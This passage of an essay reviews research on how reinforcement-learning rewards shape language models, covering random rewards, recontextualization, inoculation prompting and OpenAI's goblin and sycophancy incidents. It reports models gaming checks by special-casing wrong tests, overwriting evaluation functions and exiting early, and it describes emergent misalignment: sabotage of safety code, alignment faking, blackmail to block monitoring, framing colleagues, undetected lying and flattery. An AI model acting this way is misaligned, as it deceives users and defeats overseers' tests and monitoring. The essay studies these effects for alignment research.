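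Chen and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. A version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, while a smaller Qwen mathematics model didn't. On harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving, but two stronger models improved steadily at first. Gains from random rewards therefore aren't limited to one family of models. Leaked test questions could still have contributed, because Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

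The range of training prompts may also matter. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that random rewards can help when the prompts cover a narrow range and the model already gives the correct answer a high probability. When the prompts covered a broad range, random rewards made the model's answers more random and weakened its abilities.

### Random rewards as a probe

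In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use random rewards to measure what a model is already close to being able to do. They reason that if a model improves when its rewards contain no information about correctness, the improvement reveals something it could nearly do before training. They prove that random rewards meet this condition, since replacing the answer key with any other would leave the probability of every training run unchanged.

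They applied the method to OLMo-2, whose developers had published *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in its original training. The test problems were newly generated arithmetic word problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results. An early checkpoint gained less than a point on average from either correct or random rewards. A checkpoint from the end of the main training stage, which used mostly web text, started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points from correct rewards but 4.3 from random ones. A checkpoint from soon after the developers switched to more selective, task-focused text started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards.

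That last average came from four of eight runs, which reached between 59% and 77.5%. The effect also varied widely across twelve checkpoints from the later stage, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. A low starting score also favours positive averages, because a run that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain far more. Undirected changes to the model could therefore produce an average gain if good performance were close enough to reach by chance.

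Mao and colleagues tested Chen and colleagues' explanation more directly. They took the checkpoints just before and just after the change of text, saved a set of answers from each, and assigned the answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs per combination.

| Who wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier checkpoint | Average gain of the later checkpoint |
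| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, and one of its runs reached 80% after training on the earlier checkpoint's answers. Both checkpoints learned from identical data, so the share of right answers in that data can't explain the difference between the columns, and the network's state before training must matter too.

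In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random strings of text. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one checkpoint's score on real arithmetic problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though it saw no such problems during this training. Without the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. The most likely explanation is that the updates changed how the model responded to the instruction. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

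They call the underlying quantity *reachability*, the best average performance that training can achieve from a given starting model under set limits:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $B$ is the training budget, $\mathcal{A}$ is any permitted training method, and $J$ measures performance. Random-reward training is one permitted method, so its average result gives a lower bound on the defined quantity. The definition describes how much a model can improve but doesn't identify the mechanism. Even so, these experiments are good evidence that neither leaked answers nor the model's current accuracy fully accounts for the gains.

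### Rewards that are wrong some of the time

A coin toss is an extreme case of a common problem. The programs that check language models' answers make mistakes, often by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. If the errors depend only on whether an answer is right, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

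$$J = 1 - (\text{share of wrong answers accepted}) - (\text{share of right answers rejected})$$

This $J$ is a property of the checker, unlike the performance measure above. A perfect checker has $J = 1$ and a coin toss has $J = 0$. When $J$ is positive, the errors don't change the ranking of policies, so the optimal-policy view and the middle position predict the same final behaviour if training lasts long enough.

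Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives $J = 0.2$. A Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%. The type of error can also matter. In a study of code-writing models with $J = 0.3$, the final score was 16.0 when the reward mostly erred by rejecting good programs and 14.6 when it mostly erred by accepting bad ones. Those two rewards rank policies identically, so the difference in scores supports the learning-trajectory view, though the difference is small and training had a fixed budget.

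Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful than random errors. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The optimal-policy view predicts this, because writing "python" earns the same reward as solving the problem. The view is therefore useful for identifying the most dangerous errors, but it doesn't reliably predict how much random error a particular model can tolerate.

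Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that how well a model tolerates noisy rewards depends largely on its earlier training. Qwen models coped with many wrong labels in mathematics, but a Llama model did worse on new problems once at least half the labels were wrong. Its training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong labels. After a Llama model trained on more mathematical text and examples of written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning, it learned successfully from noisy rewards, although the reward problem had not changed. In the coin-toss experiments, too, changing the model mattered far more than changing the chance of a reward.

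These studies support the claim that updates can move a model in a consistent direction even when the reward favours no direction, but they measure accuracy, not values such as honesty.

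## Experiments that hold the rewarded answers fixed and vary the reasoning or the prompt

A language model can reach a correct answer by working through the problem, or by considering how to cheat and then deciding not to. It can give that answer under instructions that forbid cheating or allow it. A reward that depends only on the answer is the same in all these cases. Researchers can therefore keep the rewarded answers fixed, change the reasoning or the prompt, and see whether training produces a different model.

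### Honest answers that made a model cheat more

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with the tests its code had to pass. One test for each problem was wrong. For example, a test for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, so to pass it a program has to *special-case*, which means checking for the test's input and returning the expected answer.

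The researchers wanted to make the model special-case more often without training it on any special-cased answers. They first added an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and the model special-cased in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers per problem and discarded the special-cased ones, using another language model as a judge and checking by hand, which left 146 honest answers. Finally, they deleted the instruction from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce those answers, including the reasoning that came before the code.

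On new problems of the same kind, the trained model special-cased significantly more often than the original. A control model, trained on honest answers with the instruction left in place, special-cased less often than before training. Swapping the prompt this way is a form of recontextualization, which means generating answers under one prompt and training on them under another.

The model often reasoned about the tests before giving an honest answer. Azarbal and colleagues report that, by the judge's count, 50% of these reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In the example with the three numbers, the model considered a workaround for the wrong test, decided to "implement the correct logic first", and wrote an honest program.

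The probability of a whole response shows how this could increase cheating. If $x$ is the problem, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the code, then

$$\log \pi(r,a \mid x) = \log \pi(r \mid x) + \log \pi(a \mid x, r)$$

Training makes the reasoning more likely, including reasoning about how to get past the tests. It also makes honest code more likely to follow that reasoning.

Suppose the instruction makes the model consider special-casing half the time, and the model then does so in 56% of those cases, which gives the observed 28%. About 31% of the honest answers would still contain reasoning about special-casing. Suppose also that without the instruction, the untrained model considers special-casing only 10% of the time. The table shows two possible results of training the model on the honest answers. All the numbers except the 28% are invented.

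| | Considers special-casing | Special-cases after considering it | Special-cases overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 56% | 5.6% |
| After training, if only the reasoning changes | 31% | 56% | 17% |
| After training, if the code also becomes much more honest | 31% | 18% | 5.6% |

Cheating rises unless the model becomes about three times less likely to special-case once it has considered doing so. By the same arithmetic, the effect should depend on the starting model. A model that already considered special-casing 80% of the time would consider it less often after imitating these answers.

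The results on other models fit this pattern. The researchers trained several of OpenAI's models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Training with the instruction deleted increased special-casing in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. In every model, though, the rate ended higher than after training with the instruction kept.

Those results also help rule out *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text doesn't express that trait. Subliminal learning seems to work mainly between closely related models, so an effect that appears in all the models probably comes at least partly from the content of the reasoning. The effect was largest in GPT-4o-mini itself, where subliminal learning may have added to it.

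### What the experiment can't separate

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly show what reinforcement learning does. The two methods are closely related, because a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for honest answers and 0 for the rest also raises the probability of the honest ones. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, the model would keep generating new answers under the training prompt. Any answers that special-cased would get a reward of 0, and with a baseline they would become less likely.

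The sample is also small, and most of the evidence comes from one kind of coding problem. A multiple-choice version, where the model picked either an honest or a special-cased program, gave the same result, so cheating that the judge missed does not explain it.

Azarbal and colleagues also did not run a control that trains on the code alone. If cheating still rose without the reasoning, something in the programs themselves would have to cause the increase. They agreed with readers that this control would be valuable. They also predicted that choosing answers so that the reasoning mentions the tests half as often would shrink the effect by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models.

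In one comparison, training on only honest answers with the instruction to special-case deleted produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only special-cased answers. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the ordinary training kept the instruction, and that model could therefore learn to cheat when told to. Cheating rose the most when the researchers trained on special-cased answers and deleted the instruction.

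Turner counts the experiment as a success for his view of reward as reinforcement, and he had suggested beforehand that perfect labels might still go wrong. The experiment supports this view better for written reasoning than for the computations inside the network, which were the subject of his original claim. Training clearly made a kind of written reasoning more common. It is almost true by definition that reward reinforces written reasoning, because the training method treats those words as part of the output. The claim about hidden computations remains an inference, because an update makes the rewarded words more likely through whatever change to the network achieves this most easily, and that change need not strengthen the computation that first produced them.

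The direction of the change is hard to explain on the optimal-policy view. Special-casing was never rewarded here, so an optimal policy would never do it, yet training on only honest answers made the model more likely to special-case. A defender of the view could reply that 146 examples leave a model far from any optimum, and that continued training with new answers would lower the rate. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A defender who makes this reply also accepts that the labels alone don't predict how a model will behave if the developer stops training early.

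### The same swap in reverse

If removing an instruction to cheat makes a model cheat more, adding one might make it cheat less. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, tested this with rewards that were actually faulty. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the faulty reward scores them. Before the update, the researchers replace the prompt with a more permissive one. The update therefore never pairs rewarded misbehaviour with the prompt that discouraged it, and good answers become examples of behaving well even when misbehaviour is permitted.

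In the published experiments, recontextualization reduced four kinds of specification gaming without changing the reward: writing chat answers that satisfy a crude scoring rule at the expense of quality, special-casing wrong tests, overwriting the function that evaluates the code, and flattering the user.

The chat experiment separates the effect of switching prompts between generation and training from the effect of the prompts themselves. For each request, the researchers generated 50 answers with GPT-4.1-mini and trained on the one that best satisfied the crude rule. When they used the same prompt for generating and training, gaming increased, whether the prompt discouraged it, allowed it or didn't mention it. When the generating prompt discouraged gaming and the training prompt encouraged it, the gaming score fell by 0.34 on a scale of 0 to 10. The opposite switch raised it by more than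 a point. A general invitation to overfit the scoring criteria worked better than one that included the exact trick, so a developer may not need to know in advance how the reward will fail.

In the coding experiment, the reward counted the tests a program passed, including one incorrect test. Ordinary training raised the share of special-cased programs to as much as 33%. With recontextualization, the best version special-cased about 11% of the time and solved more than 53% of the problems correctly.

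To study flattery, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a reward that counted both quality and agreement with the user's opinions. Recontextualization reduced the flattery while keeping the quality of ordinary training. It scored about 16.5 on a measure that rewarded quality and penalised flattery, compared with 15.5 for ordinary training.

An earlier version of the work included a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. The researchers used it to build a reward model from examples scored 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. If the detector's misses were random, lying would average $0.3 \times 2 - 0.7 = -0.1$, less than the 1 for honesty, so a model could score higher by lying only if it learned which lies go undetected. Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by as much as 48.6 percentage points. When the model instead generated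 its answers under an instruction to be honest and then trained on them under a neutral prompt, the rate fell by 1.7 points.

The researchers later found another cause for that last result, which had looked like strong evidence. They trained with GRPO, which clips updates based on the ratio of a word's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer, but they had calculated the two probabilities under different prompts. A word with a probability of 20% under the generating prompt and 30% under the training prompt starts with a ratio of 1.5, above the usual limit of 1.2, so a good answer that contains it can't make the word more likely. Many answers therefore had no effect on the model. Random prompts worked about as well as meaningful ones, and so did imposing similar ratios on ordinary training. The meaning of the prompt still made some difference, but much of the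 benefit came from the model learning less. The researchers now recommend a different ratio.

Recontextualization has a cost when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception by itself:

| | Deception | Reward in training | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 11.2% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary training | 4.4% | 1.97 | 1.90 |
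| Recontextualization | 6.0% | 1.81 | 1.71 |

The true reward here is zero for every deceptive answer, and recontextualization lowered this reward by 10% relative to ordinary training. It can also make a model worse at following instructions, which is unsurprising, since the training pairs instructions to lie with mostly honest answers. On a standard test of instruction following, one recontextualized model fell from 68% to about 51%, while the best ordinary runs stayed around 65%.

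How strongly these results count against the optimal-policy view depends on which prompts were in training. If a model trains under "lie to the user" and researchers test it under a neutral prompt, the training reward doesn't determine what is optimal in the test, so the result doesn't refute the view. The result is harder for the view to explain when the model trains on the neutral prompt itself, with answers it wrote under a stricter one. Gaming is still optimal under the neutral prompt, but the model games less than it would after ordinary training. A defender of the view has to reply that the stricter prompt kept most of the gaming out of the data, so the model seldom received the rewards that would have led it to the optimum. That explanation is correct, and it is also what the learning-trajectory view predicts.

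### Permission to cheat

The next experiments reward cheating and change only whether the prompt allows it. *Inoculation prompting* means telling the model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable, so that learning the behaviour doesn't lead to wider misconduct. Unlike recontextualization, it normally uses the same prompt to generate responses and to train on them.

It is meant to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary reward hacking can cause this misalignment. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, used real coding tasks from the training of its Claude models. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, such as ending the program with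 a success code before any test has run, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked.

The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help with the code for their safety study, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat, but it stayed misaligned in coding tasks.

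They then repeated the training with one line of the prompt changed to say that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on the other tests was 75% to 90% lower. Prompts that forbade cheating increased misalignment. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that models trained under the strictest warnings ended up the most misaligned. Training rewarded all these models for the same tricks, and by the end they used them about equally often.

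One explanation is that the model learns what kind of character it is from what training rewards. Cheating against orders fits a character who breaks rules and might also sabotage and lie, while cheating with permission fits one who does what people ask.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt takes some of the credit. In the earlier toy robot, each reward strengthened every active signal in proportion to its strength. Suppose a model cheats with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where

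$$z = w_{\text{always}} + w_{\text{permit}}\,x$$

and $x$ is the strength of the signal that the prompt permits cheating. Both weights start at 0, so $w_{\text{permit}}$ always equals $x$ times $w_{\text{always}}$. Now train the model until it cheats 95% of the time, then remove the permission. If the training prompt had no such signal, it still cheats 95% of the time. With a signal of strength 1 it cheats 81% of the time, and with strength 3 it cheats 57% of the time. The stronger the permission, the less of the habit attaches to everything else.

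This toy model predicts that prompts which strongly encourage a behaviour should also be the best at containing it. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports such a correlation in supervised training, but it is noisy, so developers may struggle to choose a good prompt in advance. In some of those experiments, the benefit shrank when training lasted longer. In reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised training on a fixed set of examples, the permissive prompt can make cheating more common in the data, because the model writes its answers under that prompt. This may be why inoculated models in Anthropic's experiments still learned to cheat.

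### Does the effect replicate?

Two groups have tried to reproduce Anthropic's result on models that anyone can download, with different outcomes.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with wrong tests. They measured misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1 by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour, and two came from staged dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could frame a colleague to gain influence. Models that learned to cheat without permission cheated almost every time by the end of training and scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

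In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute trained models from two open families. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. One of the worst models framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one dilemma but misbehaved in only 4% of trials of another, about monitoring. When they compared six prompts on a 7-billion-parameter model, inoculation gave no clear benefit, and the highest rates of misbehavior on those two dilemmas came from models trained with inoculation prompts.

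That comparison had one run per prompt, and the model showed little misalignment for inoculation to remove. The training also included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which in related runs seemed to reduce the spread of misconduct. So the failure is better evidence about how often emergent misalignment appears than about whether permission prevents it. Golechha and colleagues suggest that smaller open models may associate cheating with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, or have a weaker sense of themselves as the one cheating, either of which would weaken the effect.

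The penalty also changed the models' reasoning. Models trained with it often wrote about an honest solution and then cheated anyway, while those trained without it wrote about the trick they were going to use and showed more misalignment elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that has memorised a trick may learn less about itself than one that reasons its way to the trick each time. They offer this as a hypothesis, because only a few runs support it and the penalty also restrains everything else the model learns.

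An inoculation prompt also has to fit the behaviour it permits. Jose found in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026) that simple prompts failed on a set of realistic reward hacks, and the only prompt that worked borrowed heavily from the one that had generated the data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation with penalties for detected cheating in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best of the methods performed about as well as training without a loophole.

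A related proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), would label each training example with the kind of evaluation behind it. The paper contrasts this with inoculation, which tries to cut the link between the faulty reward and later behaviour. A label would keep the link but let the model learn how behaviour should change with the evaluation. So far, only two small proof-of-concept experiments support the idea.

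### Is a different prompt a different task?

Cheating earned full reward under either prompt, so the models don't differ at the end of training on the usual test of the optimal-policy view. They do differ in dilemmas about blackmail and sabotage, which the training reward didn't cover. The optimal-policy view can't explain why changing one line of the prompt matters so much there.

A defender has a good answer, though, because an agent's state includes everything it observes, including the prompt. Rewarding the same cheating code rewards disobedience if the prompt forbids cheating and obedience if the prompt allows it. These are different tasks that share some outputs, so nobody should expect them to produce the same character. On this account, the developer's mistake was to specify a reward for disobedience, and inoculation corrects it by changing the prompt instead of the reward.

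The answer explains the results after the fact, but it relies on more than the optimal policy. The policy "cheat when told not to" is optimal for the coding tasks whether or not the model later sabotages safety research. To predict sabotage, we have to know what the model associates with cheating and which of those associations the updates strengthen.

Jose and Stastny ran an experiment in which the defender can't appeal to the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents, such as magazine articles, that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The training seemed to work, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that opinion in debates, and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. They then ran the same reinforcement learning with a prompt that gave no permission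 to reward hack.

These models became more misaligned than the ones without the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. The two groups' ranges don't overlap, and a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model more likely to blackmail. But misalignment rose well beyond that level as the model learned to cheat, and dropping the blackmail test from the average didn't change the conclusion.

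These models started cheating sooner, but Jose and Stastny doubt that this earned them more reward for cheating. Once every answer in a group is a successful cheat, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero and the updates stop. Each run therefore contains roughly one transition from honesty to cheating, whenever it happens.

They also used about 19,000 documents to create a new association, describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model that read these documents and then learned to cheat gave many more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone.

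The same reward can lead to different values depending on what the model learned beforehand, and developers can sometimes choose those values. Training on the documents easily created a new association but didn't break the old one between cheating and wrongdoing. Jose and Stastny suggest that the training may even have strengthened the old association enough to outweigh any protective effect. A few hundred million words may also be too few to outweigh the model's original training data. Jose and Stastny tested one model and one set of tasks, so a better or larger collection of documents might still work.

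This is good evidence for the learning-trajectory view, because the route mattered a great deal. It also complicates that view, because anyone who had questioned the model before reinforcement learning would have wrongly expected the documents to protect it.

### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

A more direct way to influence reasoning is to reward it. *Outcome rewards* score the final answer, and *process rewards* score each step. Choosing between them is the language-model version of choosing between sparse and dense rewards.

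In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of training on final answers alone and training on reasoning steps. On primary-school mathematics problems, the two methods gave about as many correct answers, and training on final answers needed less human labelling. But it left more mistakes in the reasoning behind those answers. The researchers needed feedback on the steps, or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback, to get sound reasoning. They reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

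The learning-trajectory view's explanation is that when a model makes a mistake and still gets the right answer, an outcome reward strengthens the mistake along with everything else. But on average, training discourages flaws that make a right answer less likely. Suppose half of a model's attempts contain a flawed step and reach the right answer 60% of the time, while the rest are sound and reach it 90% of the time. The average reward is 0.75. Relative to that baseline, flawed attempts get −0.15 on average and sound ones +0.15. Training fails to discourage a flaw only if the flaw doesn't affect the answer, as when two errors cancel or the model writes down reasoning it doesn't use.

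The optimal-policy view explains the same result without referring to updates. An outcome reward scores a right answer with bad reasoning as highly as any other right answer, while a process reward scores it lower. The two rewards therefore have different optimal policies, so their difference isn't due to density alone.

How a developer combines the step scores can change the optimum even more. Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to a sound step and 0.1 to a wrong one. The table compares three solutions to a problem that needs three steps.

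| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score | Last score minus first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three sound steps | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Three sound steps, then three harmless repeats | 5.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Five sound steps, then a wrong one | 4.6 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, repeating a harmless step counts its score twice. The long wrong solution then beats the short correct one, even if a correct answer earns an extra point. Language models learn to exploit this, much as the bicycle learned to ride in circles. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that models trained on step scores learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps. One of their remedies was to reward the difference between neighbouring scores. The sum of these differences stays within a fixed range however long the solution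 is, much as in potential-based shaping.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proposed using the lowest score instead, in *Stop Summation*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a step is the sum of the rewards from there on:

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n$$

They replaced this with

$$\min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_n)$$

so that a solution is only as good as its weakest remaining step, and extra steps can't raise its value. In their experiments on a Qwen mathematics model, training on the sum collapsed almost at once. Training on the minimum matched the performance of a reward for correct final answers in about 30% as many training steps. Adding checked final answers for a tenth of the problems reduced the remaining gaming further.

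Both remedies removed a bad optimum, as the optimal-policy view recommends. The effect of density was on the speed of learning. These studies measured whether answers and steps were correct, not whether the model became more honest. Rewarding only answers might change a model's honesty, but this is untested, and there are arguments for either direction. Outcome rewards leave bad reasoning in place if it doesn't harm the answer. Process rewards could teach a model to write acceptable steps while it does something else, as Golechha and colleagues' models did when they described an honest solution and then cheated.

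A model trained on outcome rewards can also learn to cheat when cheating gains it nothing. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to overwrite the function that checked its code after about 80 to 100 training steps. It eventually tried this on nearly every problem, including those it had solved correctly. In some runs, it later gave fewer correct solutions alongside the overwrite and more answers that relied on the overwrite alone. A correct program passes without the overwrite, and a wrong one passes if the overwrite works, so the reward favored neither kind of answer. Testing the same model on problems without the loophole would measure the difference between the two.

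## What deployed models show

Companies that train language models for the public combine many rewards in one run and often reuse text written by earlier models. When a model misbehaves, the company can search its records for the reward responsible, but it rarely repeats the training without that reward. The company's explanation is therefore weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, though it is about models that millions of people use.

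### Goblins outside the personality that earned them

After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1, a new ChatGPT model, was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. Most of these uses were metaphors, such as calling something a little goblin, and the company wasn't especially worried.

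The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that they clustered in responses from the "Nerdy" personality, a user-selected option that added a system prompt telling the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

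The prompt accounts for some of this. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The optimal-policy view can explain the goblins that appeared under the Nerdy prompt, since the reward favoured them there.

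OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

The optimal policy did not require this. A language model's output depends on its prompt, so it can mention goblins under one prompt and avoid them under another. A model that mentioned goblins only under the Nerdy personality would earn as much Nerdy reward as one that mentioned them everywhere. Both policies would be optimal if goblins had no effect on the other rewards, but only the first would be if those rewards even slightly penalised irrelevant metaphors.

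A small calculation suggests what the updates did instead. While goblins are rare, we can write the chance of a mention as roughly

$$P(\text{goblin}) \approx e^{\,w_{\text{always}} + w_{\text{Nerdy}}\,x}$$

where $x$ is 1 with the Nerdy prompt and 0 without it. Suppose the rates start at 1% with the prompt and 0.01% without. Raising $w_{\text{always}}$ by 1.1 roughly triples both, while raising $w_{\text{Nerdy}}$ by 1.1 triples only the first. Near-equal proportional rises therefore suggest that most of the lesson went into the shared weight. This also explains how goblins could spread everywhere and stay concentrated in one personality, because tripling both rates leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

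I take this to be the best evidence for the learning-trajectory view from a deployed model.

However, OpenAI trained on many rewards at once and describes no run without the Nerdy reward, so another reward could also have favoured goblins in ordinary conversation.

### The habit returns in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured goblins. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

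OpenAI attributes the goblins to a feedback loop. The reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to mention them. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

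Reusing answers as fine-tuning data makes the cause much harder to isolate. A model that perfectly imitated its fine-tuning examples would mention goblins as often as they do. So mentioning goblins may have been optimal for GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, whatever the Nerdy reward had done to earlier models. If the model wrote an answer mentioning goblins under the Nerdy prompt and OpenAI paired it with an ordinary prompt, fine-tuning would directly teach the model to mention goblins without the personality, much as recontextualization moves behaviour between prompts. OpenAI doesn't say which prompts it used.

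Separating these causes would take four training runs, one for each combination of including or omitting the Nerdy reward and the reused answers. OpenAI's fix removed the reward and the creature-filled data together, so if goblins disappear from later models, we still won't know which mattered more.

### Goblins in a controlled experiment

The case prompted Zhao, Wu and colleagues to train the same habit into two small open models for *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They fine-tuned copies on answers that always mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each copy. One of these prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. A model trained with that line mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often with it than with other prompts, so here the habit was mostly limited to the prompt used in training.

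The habit spread if the model had learned it earlier without a system prompt. The table gives averages for three prompts used in the second stage.

| Training on goblin answers | Goblins under the second-stage prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the second-stage prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under the second-stage prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

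The second stage alone left goblins at 0.4% elsewhere, but after the first stage, it raised them elsewhere by about 22 points. Zhao and colleagues think that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that a habit spreads when training changes this character. In one of the two models, the habit stayed more confined to its training prompt the further that prompt had moved the network's internal state from its default before training, with an average correlation of 0.72.

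Something similar could have happened at OpenAI. If reused answers had already made mentioning goblins part of the model's default character, later Nerdy rewards would have strengthened that habit everywhere. This is a conjecture, because the experiment used small models and imitation, while OpenAI's Nerdy reward acted through reinforcement learning.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment whose result is harder to reconcile with the optimal-policy view. They trained a Qwen model with the loophole from *Steering RL Training*, which let it pass by overwriting the function that checked its answers. After ordinary training, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. They then added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, applied only when there was no system prompt. A policy that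 cheated under the training prompt and behaved normally without a system prompt would have collected the full reward and avoided the penalty. Instead, cheating fell to 0.2% under the training prompt and to zero under the other three prompt conditions, while the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. The researchers suggest that the penalty made cheating so rare everywhere that there was little of it for the reward to reinforce.

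Training a habit can also change traits that the training didn't target. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found that these side effects have a structure but are hard to predict. The best forecast assumed that a model would change as other models had under the same method and data, which gave a correlation of 0.71 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.63 for GRPO. A developer that can't afford to repeat a large run might therefore learn something about its side effects by repeating it on a cheaper model.

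### A reward that made flattery pay

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

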